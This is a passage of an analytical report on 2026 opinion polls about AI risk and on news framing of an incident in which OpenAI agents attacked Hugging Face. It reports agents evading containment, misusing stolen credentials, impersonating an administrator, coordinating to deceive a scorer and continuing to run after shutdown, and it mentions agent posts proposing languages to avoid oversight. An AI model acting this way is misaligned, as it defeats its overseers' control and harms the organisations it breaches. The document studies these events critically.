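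Refusals like that can badly distort a result. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about losing control. If 30% of the worried and 10% of the others reply, the survey receives 60 worried answers and 80 others. The survey result is then that 43% of researchers are very worried, when the true figure is 20%. If the unworried are more likely to reply, the survey underestimates worry instead. A large sample does not correct this, so a survey with thousands of respondents can be less accurate than a small one that nearly everybody answered.

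Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, put the most direct recent question about control to 111 American national security professionals rather than to AI researchers. The respondents included current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents put the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

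That wording is hard to interpret. Each respondent set their own threshold, so one might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and another 20%, and we can't tell from the result how likely either thought a catastrophe was. In an interview about the survey, Tkeshelashvili described the finding as being about humans losing control of AI, which is narrower than AI-induced catastrophe. Because the survey had only 111 respondents, the finding is best read as a sign that concern about control has reached the security establishment.

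### Experts and the public on the same question

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked them for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

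Experts who work on AI thought serious harm more likely than the public did, even though they might be expected to play down its dangers. But the question did not separate loss of control from other kinds of harm. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and some were thinking of people using AI as a weapon. The harm could also be far smaller than the disasters Soares and Cotra describe.

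The institute asked experts about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. This difference helps to explain why people who disagree about the future of AI also disagree about what the summer's incidents mean.

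These numbers are careful statements of belief, but forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, as they do with elections or cybercrime losses. The superforecasters' agreement with the experts on the smaller event is mildly reassuring about the experts' judgement, since most superforecasters don't make their living from AI. The public's figure is lower, but a person who puts the chance of a disaster at 35% can be more frightened by it than an expert who puts it at 62%, and pollsters usually ask about the fear.

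## What opinion polls find

By September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they were worried about AI and wanted people to keep control of it. Whether the summer's incidents caused that worry is much less clear, because the measures that best compare opinion before and after July barely changed, and most of the large increases came earlier. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded, with the share of Americans who appear troubled by dangerous AI ranging from 6% to about 80%.

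### Survival, agents and human control

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, covers both human survival and autonomous agents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the survival question in full: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of American adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

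The question did not specify how AI would threaten anyone, so respondents could have been thinking of a system that escapes its makers or of a terrorist who uses an obedient one to design a virus. When the poll asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and most of the rest gave no opinion. Even if everyone who chose agents was among the 73% concerned about survival, at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose agents as the greater danger. The 73% is therefore not the share of adults who fear losing control of AI.

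The 33% who fear autonomous agents more than the people who use AI understates how many people fear the agents, because someone who is very afraid of both, but slightly more afraid of the people, is counted in the 52%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026), published the same week and apparently about the same poll, says that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which is a weaker response than "terrified" in Landymore's title suggests.

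The most direct question about control comes from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, an institute at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. The survey didn't ask what people would give up for these goals, which made it easy to rate them all as important.

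Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that the main worry was jobs, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*. A person can fear both losing work to AI and losing control of it, and may express either fear depending on what the interviewer asks.

A separate issue of control arises when an organisation lets AI make decisions about people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. More would accept AI as an assistant, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Roughly half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) would keep AI out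 altogether.

A bank can stop checking its automated loan refusals without any agent breaking out of its controls. The Rutgers result is therefore better evidence about passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions, than about break-ins. It also suggests that the public objects to the missing approval step even when the system works as its makers intended.

### From 80% to 6%

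The lowest figures come from a poll by the magazine The Argument. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and that 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Set beside the September polls, it shows how much depends on what a question asks people to judge:

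| What people judged | Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Concern | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Size of a risk | AI destroying humanity | About two-thirds see a moderate risk | The Express Tribune |
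| Which of two dangers is worse | Autonomous agents, or people using AI | 33% agents | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Likelihood | Human extinction because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| Rank among all issues | AI | 6% in their top two | Jain |

People can be very concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely. The survival question contains the words "future", "could" and "potentially", and someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% can honestly answer that they are very concerned. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim. Some of the gap between 73% and 27% may reflect the months between the polls, or the difference between adults and registered voters, but no series in this section moved by anything close to 46 points over the summer.

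The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. In May, the Bentley-Gallup survey also asked about harm and good. Nearly four in ten respondents said more harm, according to Semafor, and only 9% said more good. As Roser explains, many people choose a middle answer when they can.

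In Quinnipiac's survey, which offered no middle answer, 55% of respondents were critics and 34% were supporters. In Gallup's, which offered one, nearly 40% were critics and 9% were supporters. Critics therefore outnumbered supporters by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's survey and by about four to one in Gallup's. Campaigners could quote Quinnipiac to show more critics or Gallup to show fewer supporters. The results aren't perfectly comparable, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and the surveys were two months apart.

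Many people also have no settled view. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer to questions about AI, and that on some questions the share who choose it reaches the high teens or low twenties. If a survey does not offer that option, those people have to pick a side, skip the question or volunteer that they don't know.

Support for stopping AI development varies with how the question is asked. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options in September, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven.

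The difference may arise because people who accept a pause when it is the only option prefer a slowdown when they can choose only one. It probably does not mean that half the supporters of a pause changed their minds. In the institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. The CBS poll also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

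### Random samples and volunteers

Pew, Gallup, AP-NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center use probability panels, made up of people the pollster selected at random from the population and invited to join. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and weights it to resemble the population. The Rutgers survey also used a nonprobability sample.

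Roser left opt-in polls out of a comparison of five surveys because their results can be misleading. As an example, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

Errors like this affect rare opinions much more than common ones. Suppose a tenth of respondents click yes or no at random to get through a survey. An opinion that 3% of people hold then appears at about 8%, while one that 63% hold appears at about 62%. So an opt-in poll may be a reasonable guide to whether most people think AI is moving too fast, but still badly overstate how many hold some extreme view. Random selection avoids volunteers who sign up for the rewards, though many of the people selected decline to take part.

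### Before and after July

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the incidents frightened the public, polls taken after that date should show more concern than polls taken before it.

Public opinion on the pace of AI hardly changed between February and September 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of American adults held that view in February. The Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71% in May, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 63% among 1,559 adult citizens on 25–27 July, just after OpenAI's acknowledgement, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September.

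The matching figures of 63%, 63% and 64% look like perfect stability, but the other answers differ:

| Answer | Pew, February | YouGov, July | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 24% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Unsure or no answer | 16% | 11% | 1% |
| Too fast, among those who chose one of the three | 75% | 71% | 65% |

Among people who expressed a view, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was ten points lower in September than in February. This is probably due more to differences between the questionnaires than to a change in public opinion. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds, and people without a firm opinion may well choose "about right". Either way, the polls show no sign that the share who think AI is moving too fast has risen.

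A better comparison uses one pollster and one question. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September. The March sample had 1,397 adults. If interviewers had chosen them by simple random sampling, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,397) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Both polls can be off by chance, so the margin for the change between them is larger than for either alone. If the September sample was about the same size, it is:

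√(2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.7 points

The observed change is a fall of two points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly six points to a rise of nearly two. The range is actually wider, because weighting a sample to match the population adds uncertainty. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.1 points for AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews, but AP-NORC reports a margin of 2.9. If weighting has the same effect on Quinnipiac's polls, the margin for the change is about five points, and the true change could be anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of three. We can't tell from these two polls whether opinion shifted a little, but a surge is very unlikely.

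YouGov's figure fell from 71% in May to 63% in July. The July poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the May poll had a similar margin, the same arithmetic gives a margin of about 4.7 points for the change, and the fall is well outside it. Though statistically significant, the fall may have nothing to do with the break-in at Hugging Face, which is unlikely to have reassured people. The May figure may have been unusually high for other reasons. Neighbouring questions can also affect answers, and the July poll included questions about military spending and nuclear weapons.

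Distrust of AI's ethical judgement also seems to have changed little. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* describes a late-spring poll in which more than 70% of Democrats, Republicans, men and women did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. In late July, YouGov found that 73% of all citizens did not.

Other series did rise, some of them steeply:

| Series | Earlier | Later | Change |
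|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life, Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| More harm than good, Semafor on Bentley-Gallup | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (May 2026) | About +8 |
| Angry about AI, Rutgers University | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July 2026) | +11 |

The first two rises and the sharpest rise among young adults were complete before July. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 39% in 2024. Among all adults, the share in Pew's surveys rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52% in June 2026. The Rutgers interviews took place both before and after 21 July, and their results are compared with 2024, so they can't show when anger rose.

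Worry about jobs seems to explain much of this concern better than fear of escaped agents does. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

The best hint that concern rose after July comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll of 18–21 September. But by then, leaders of AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown. The Politico poll also followed warnings from industry figures. A rise in September could therefore be a response to the incidents, the executives' statements or news coverage of both, and comparing polls from two dates cannot separate these causes.

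How many respondents knew about the incidents also matters, but the results above do not separate those who had heard of the Hugging Face attack from those who had not. Quinnipiac's press release opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but that is the pollster's introduction to its findings and doesn't show what respondents had in mind. General knowledge of AI is limited. When Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, no better than guessing.

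If half the public had heard of the attack, and it raised worry by six points among them and had no effect on anyone else, overall worry would rise by three points, which Quinnipiac's two polls could easily miss. So the polls don't rule out a real effect on people who followed the story. A person could also become much more afraid of autonomous agents without changing their mind about the pace of AI or its effect on daily life, since both questions are about AI in general.

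The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI's acknowledgement. Annenberg had already asked many of the same questions in February and March. If it asked them again, and also asked whether people had heard of the incidents, the comparison would be far stronger than one between different pollsters' surveys.

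### Worry that doesn't reach the ballot

Salience, the weight people give an issue compared with other issues, differs from worry. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought this but did not put AI among their top two issues, so only about 2% both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two.

That is around 7% of the people who expected extinction. Everyone else made up 73% of the sample, and about 4% of the sample were people in this group who named AI, which is a rate of between 5% and 6%. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but voters who believed AI would probably end humanity appear only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

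Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is too strong. Each could name only two issues, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may have chosen the economy. Others may have been thinking of a distant future, or may doubt that any politician can help. Some probably thought about the extinction question for a few seconds and have not considered it since.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed for years that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the AI poll with Jain, feared that it would take a crisis to make AI a more important issue to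 voters.

The summer's incidents may not have been that crisis, because they mostly harmed companies and government websites, and few voters lost anything. But The Argument's poll ended before the incidents became public, so it can't show whether AI has since moved up the list. Questions about whether AI should be a priority can't show this either, because the numbers were already high in the spring. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

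Repeating The Argument's two questions would help, as would exit polls from November's midterm elections if they offered AI as a possible top issue. But Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had become a prominent subject in major races by October, so a voter who names AI may be angry about one being built nearby and have no opinion about agents.

### Party, age and use

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in most of these polls, but the gap varies by question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

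The political divide is recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Rutgers University found a similar reversal in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while the overall figure had barely changed.

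If the incidents had been the main cause, conservatives would probably have become at least somewhat more worried too. Party politics is a more natural explanation. Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two Rutgers surveys and opposed slowing AI down, and partisans often adjust their views to match or oppose a president's. But liberals and conservatives may have seen different coverage of the incidents, so the incidents could still have had some effect.

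Democrats and Republicans agree much more about control. Similar shares of both told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, and Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Thirty-nine percent of adults said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

Concern about AI varies less with age than it used to. In Pew's 2024 survey, 39% of adults under 30 and 59% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about it. Two years later, the figures were 55% and 59%. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce jobs also rose, from 61% to 73%. Yet in YouGov's July poll, 22% of people under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, twice the overall figure, though 69% did not. Young adults' growing concern is therefore weak evidence of a growing fear that AI will escape control.

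In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of Americans who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. This gap doesn't show that using AI reduces worry, since people who dislike AI have a good reason not to use it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults.

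### Whom the British blame

YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility when AI systems get into other organisations' computers during internal testing, as happened at Hugging Face. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems were breached. Another 14% didn't know.

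All age groups were about equally likely to blame the company. Among people over 65, 21% blamed individual researchers, compared with 10% to 14% in other age groups.

The phrase "built and deployed" fits the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did both, but not cases where one company makes the model and someone else uses it. When the PocketOS agent deleted a database, and when the gym assistant cancelled a stranger's booking, a customer was using a model that Anthropic had built. The 56% figure doesn't show whether the public would blame the developer or the customer in such cases. The answers YouGov reports also don't include the AI system itself, so the poll doesn't show how many people would blame the agent.

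Among preventive measures, 64% of Britons supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42%) or industry self-regulation (24%). Americans also seem reluctant to let AI companies regulate themselves. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

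Neither result depends on people believing that machines will escape. Someone who thinks the Hugging Face attack was simply a failure of security engineering has just as much reason to want the company to pay for the damage.

### Fear in rich countries

Evidence from other countries is mostly about AI in general, and it suggests that Americans' views are not shared everywhere. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also places Americans among the most pessimistic. Among its American respondents, a majority called AI's current effect on society mixed, 35% called it negative, and 10% called it positive.

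The Gallup pattern and YouGov's finding that American non-users are especially negative can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Countries with heavy AI use may also have more office jobs at risk or more news about AI, which could make users and non-users alike more anxious. A comparison of countries therefore can't show that using AI makes a person afraid. The results also don't show whether people in poorer countries worry less about agents escaping control or simply expect more from AI in other parts of their lives.

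## How news coverage tells these stories

Few people read technical reports on AI incidents, so most of what the public knows about the summer's break-ins probably comes from headlines and short news stories. Journalists covering the attack on Hugging Face started from the same few facts but framed them quite differently. A frame is the choice of what an account stresses, and the communication scholar Robert Entman set out its four parts in 1993: what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge the people involved, and what to do about it.

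Suppose a parked car rolls down a hill into a shop window. One newspaper blames the driver for forgetting the handbrake and says the driver should pay for the glass. Another blames the manufacturer for selling cars with weak brakes and calls for a recall. Both stories can be accurate, but they lead readers to want different remedies.

### Five versions of one attack

Accounts of the Hugging Face attack fall roughly into five frames:

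| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine that breaks free | AI has escaped human control | The system's own cunning or drive | Frightening, with nobody in particular to blame | An off switch |
| The warning shot | Later systems will be far more dangerous | Capabilities are growing faster than control | Carrying on as before is reckless | A slowdown or a ban |
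| The security lapse | Containment failed | An open route to the internet, poor monitoring | OpenAI was careless | Better isolation, audits, incident reports |
| The company that avoids blame | Managers escape responsibility | Their decisions, and wording that conceals them | OpenAI is at fault | Investigation and liability |
| The exaggeration that serves the industry | The public and lawmakers misjudge AI | Companies gain from seeming powerful | The alarm is partly self-serving | Independent evidence before new laws |

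General news outlets often told the story as one of a machine breaking free. The Associated Press (AP) headlined its article by Ortutay and colleagues "OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control". The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked "Have we lost control?" and described OpenAI's technology as having "a mind of its own". Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, quotes another headline, "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation." These headlines are right about something important, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target and OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week. But they leave out that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards. Framing the problem as a machine with a mind of its own makes an off switch the obvious remedy, and two members of Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's admission.

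Safety researchers and campaigners prefer to call the attack a warning shot. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it "a turning point" in Fortune. Toner (2026) wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers in the world still don't know how to prevent one. OpenAI also adopted the phrase "warning shot" in August. The evidence supports this frame's emphasis on agents' growing abilities, but the frame can also make avoidable mistakes look inevitable. Readers who are told that nobody knows how to prevent such attacks have little reason to ask why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

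Security specialists mostly saw a lapse in safeguards. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" in an interview quoted in Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). This is the most practical frame, since a company can act on it immediately without settling any question about the future of AI, but it does much less to explain the models' own behaviour.

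Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case against the company in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it", and they offer instead a 64-day timeline of human decisions, from 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access, to 29 July. OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but didn't shut down the research models until 23 July. It stopped training and inference on 25 July, then found one last copy still running on 29 July. Newport also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" while it was racing to catch up with Anthropic.

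Nguyen and colleagues are right that the managers' decisions deserve at least as much attention as the agents' behaviour. But their claim that there is no evidence that these agents were uncontrollable is hard to reconcile with their own timeline, in which the company found a forgotten copy running nine days after it had identified the culprit. The company may have been able to stop its agents, but that discovery suggests it couldn't be very sure it had done so.

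Klonick, a law professor, argues that exaggeration serves the industry. OpenAI described its models as so capable and determined that they escaped a "highly isolated" environment, and in Klonick's words, "The apology doubles as an advertisement". The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. OpenAI also brought its victim into the programme that gives defenders access to its cyber models.

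Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the attack, an idea Platformer called "ridiculous". Klonick's milder argument is a good reason to read company statements sceptically, but not to assume that the danger is smaller than the company makes it look. Outsiders who examined the transcripts found many more agents, and more deception, than OpenAI's first announcement described.

Klonick thinks the framing has already affected the choice of remedy. A kill switch solves the problem of an overpowerful machine but does nothing about a company that disables its own safeguards and has no duty to tell anyone about the test. This criticism seems a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which would also require large companies to report safety incidents, but it fairly describes what the bill's name emphasises.

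One person can use several of these frames. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that a company building AI has to be able to contain it, which frames the incident as a security lapse. According to Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, he also asked CBS News what to expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained, which frames it as a warning shot.

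### Who does what in the sentence

Some of these differences are visible in the grammar of five accounts of the attack: OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) from the same day, AP's article and SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) from 23 July, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) from 9 September.

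| Account | Who acts in the headline | What comes first | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face, as partners | Hugging Face's discovery, then OpenAI's models and their reduced safeguards | The models for the attack, OpenAI for the repairs |
| Axios | OpenAI, which reports a breach | One of OpenAI's models caused it | OpenAI's model |
| Ortutay and colleagues | "Rogue AI models" | A comparison with science fiction | The models, with criticism of OpenAI further down |
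| SecureWorld | "AI guardrails" | OpenAI's confirmation, then its decision to loosen the guardrails | OpenAI |
| Techdirt | AI agents, and worried researchers | An objection to the word "rogue" | Unclear: agents do the acting, but OpenAI kept quiet about another case |

OpenAI's announcement was headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which does not mention an attacker. In the account of the break-in, the subject of nearly every sentence is "the models", which found the flaw, stole the credentials and reached the servers, but the list of repairs uses "we". Still, OpenAI disclosed the reduced safeguards in its opening paragraph, while AP first mentioned them in its third.

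That announcement does not use the word "rogue", although several headlines attributed it to the company. AP's headline was "OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free". NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), also AP copy, went further by making it an accusation. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote of "a significant security incident". Critics who accuse OpenAI of hiding behind the word are therefore partly blaming it for journalists' wording. However, OpenAI made the word an easy choice by describing models that were "hyperfocused" and went to "extreme lengths".

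SecureWorld comes closest to naming a responsible party. It reports in its second sentence that OpenAI deliberately loosened a guardrail, then describes the irony that similar guardrails on commercial models later blocked Hugging Face's investigation. It quotes Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint, who argues that not intending a model to go somewhere is no defence. But all five experts it quotes work for companies that sell security or data-management products. SecureWorld warns readers about this commercial interest when it reports two vendors' statistics, but the experts' advice deserves the same caution, because if criti-hype can help sell AI models, it can presumably also help sell protection from them.

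Sober wording isn't always neutral either. In *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*, written for another security publication, Tarre (2026) reported that the two companies "are investigating a security incident". This is accurate, but it presents the company whose software did the hacking as an investigator.

In Techdirt, Glyn Moody dismisses "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism (wording that gives a machine human traits) that is great for clickbait. Removing the word changes little, because agents are still the ones who act throughout his article. They evade containment, take over a German wiki, and impersonate its administrator by putting a Cyrillic letter in the username. Moody probably could not have avoided this entirely, because no person did those things.

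### What the first reports got wrong

OpenAI's account changed several times after most of the public had first heard it. On 28 July the company explained that its "pre-release" model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. It disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. A month later OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in May.

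News outlets covered much of this. Fortune (2026) devoted an article to Hugging Face's 23-page timeline and the few extra details from OpenAI, and Axios reported the missed warnings. CNBC covered the four accounts, as did The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, whose headline also compared the AI to a bear. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, told CNBC that in some of these cases "the front door was left open".

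Fewer outlets seem to have reported the correction about motive. On the first day, Fortune (2026) repeated OpenAI's account that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to their test, and two days later SecureWorld described an "answer key". METR then found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to fool the scorer. Techdirt reported this finding and quoted Ajeya Cotra, who was surprised by it. But other coverage after METR's report concentrated on the agents' numbers and apparent social life. Higgins cites a Politico article quoting Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network on "a whole emergent AI society", and a Time article that called the attack "a watershed moment for human culture".

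These examples can't show how common either kind of coverage was. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, says that only a few outlets, including Ars Technica, made the human origins of the attack clear. This is one reader's impression. It may be right, but nobody appears to have counted how many outlets reported the first version and later corrected it.

Not all the corrections made the story less frightening. Exposed passwords and ignored warnings make OpenAI look more careless and its models less brilliant, but hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive a scorer are more worrying than the single cheating agent described in early reports. Higgins treats the episode as a panic that later facts showed was exaggerated, and writes that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI's August account contradicts this, because it describes agents that were supposed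 to work independently.

### Moltbook, six months earlier

AI agents talking to each other had already caused a sensation in the winter. On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where only agents were supposed to post and people could only watch. The agents appeared to discuss religion, poetry and forming a union. In one widely shared post, an agent urged the others to invent their own encrypted language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines surpass human understanding. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was almost as impressed.

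Within days, coverage began to turn skeptical. Moltbook initially had no way to check that a poster was an AI agent, and Reece Rogers of Wired posted there by copying the commands that agents used. The Mac Observer reported that most of the viral screenshots came from direct human intervention. The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote, and 404 Media found that an unsecured database let anyone take over any agent on the site. Researchers at the security firm Wiz examined the exposed data and found that Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. By 6 February, MIT Technology Review was calling Moltbook "AI theater", and Karpathy had called it a dumpster fire.

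So a story about a machine society became one about human pranksters and bad security, which may also be too simple. Real agents did post on Moltbook, and how much they wrote without specific prompting is still disputed. Simon Willison dismissed the content as "slop" that replayed science fiction from the training data, but also saw it as evidence that agents had become much more powerful. A study presented in October 2026 analysed more than 500 posts that proposed new languages, either to save words or to avoid human oversight. The text of a post doesn't show whether a person asked for it, so reading the posts can't establish how many of these proposals agents made without being asked.

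Reporters who looked into Moltbook found people behind activity that early stories had attributed to machines. Anyone who remembered this in July had good reason to suspect that people were behind the Hugging Face attack too. But METR found that the attack involved hundreds of agents, not the one or two models described in early stories. The evidence was also stronger than the screenshots that made Moltbook famous, which anyone could have staged. Hugging Face had server logs, and METR had about 1,300 transcripts.

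### What larger samples show

Researchers have analysed thousands of news articles about AI, but none of the studies described here covers the 2026 incidents. The comparison of five accounts is therefore only an illustration, and it uses articles chosen because they differ. A proper test would take every article on the attack from a fixed list of outlets. Coders who didn't know the source would record who or what acts in the headline, how early the lowered safeguards are mentioned, and whether the outlet later corrected its account of the motive.

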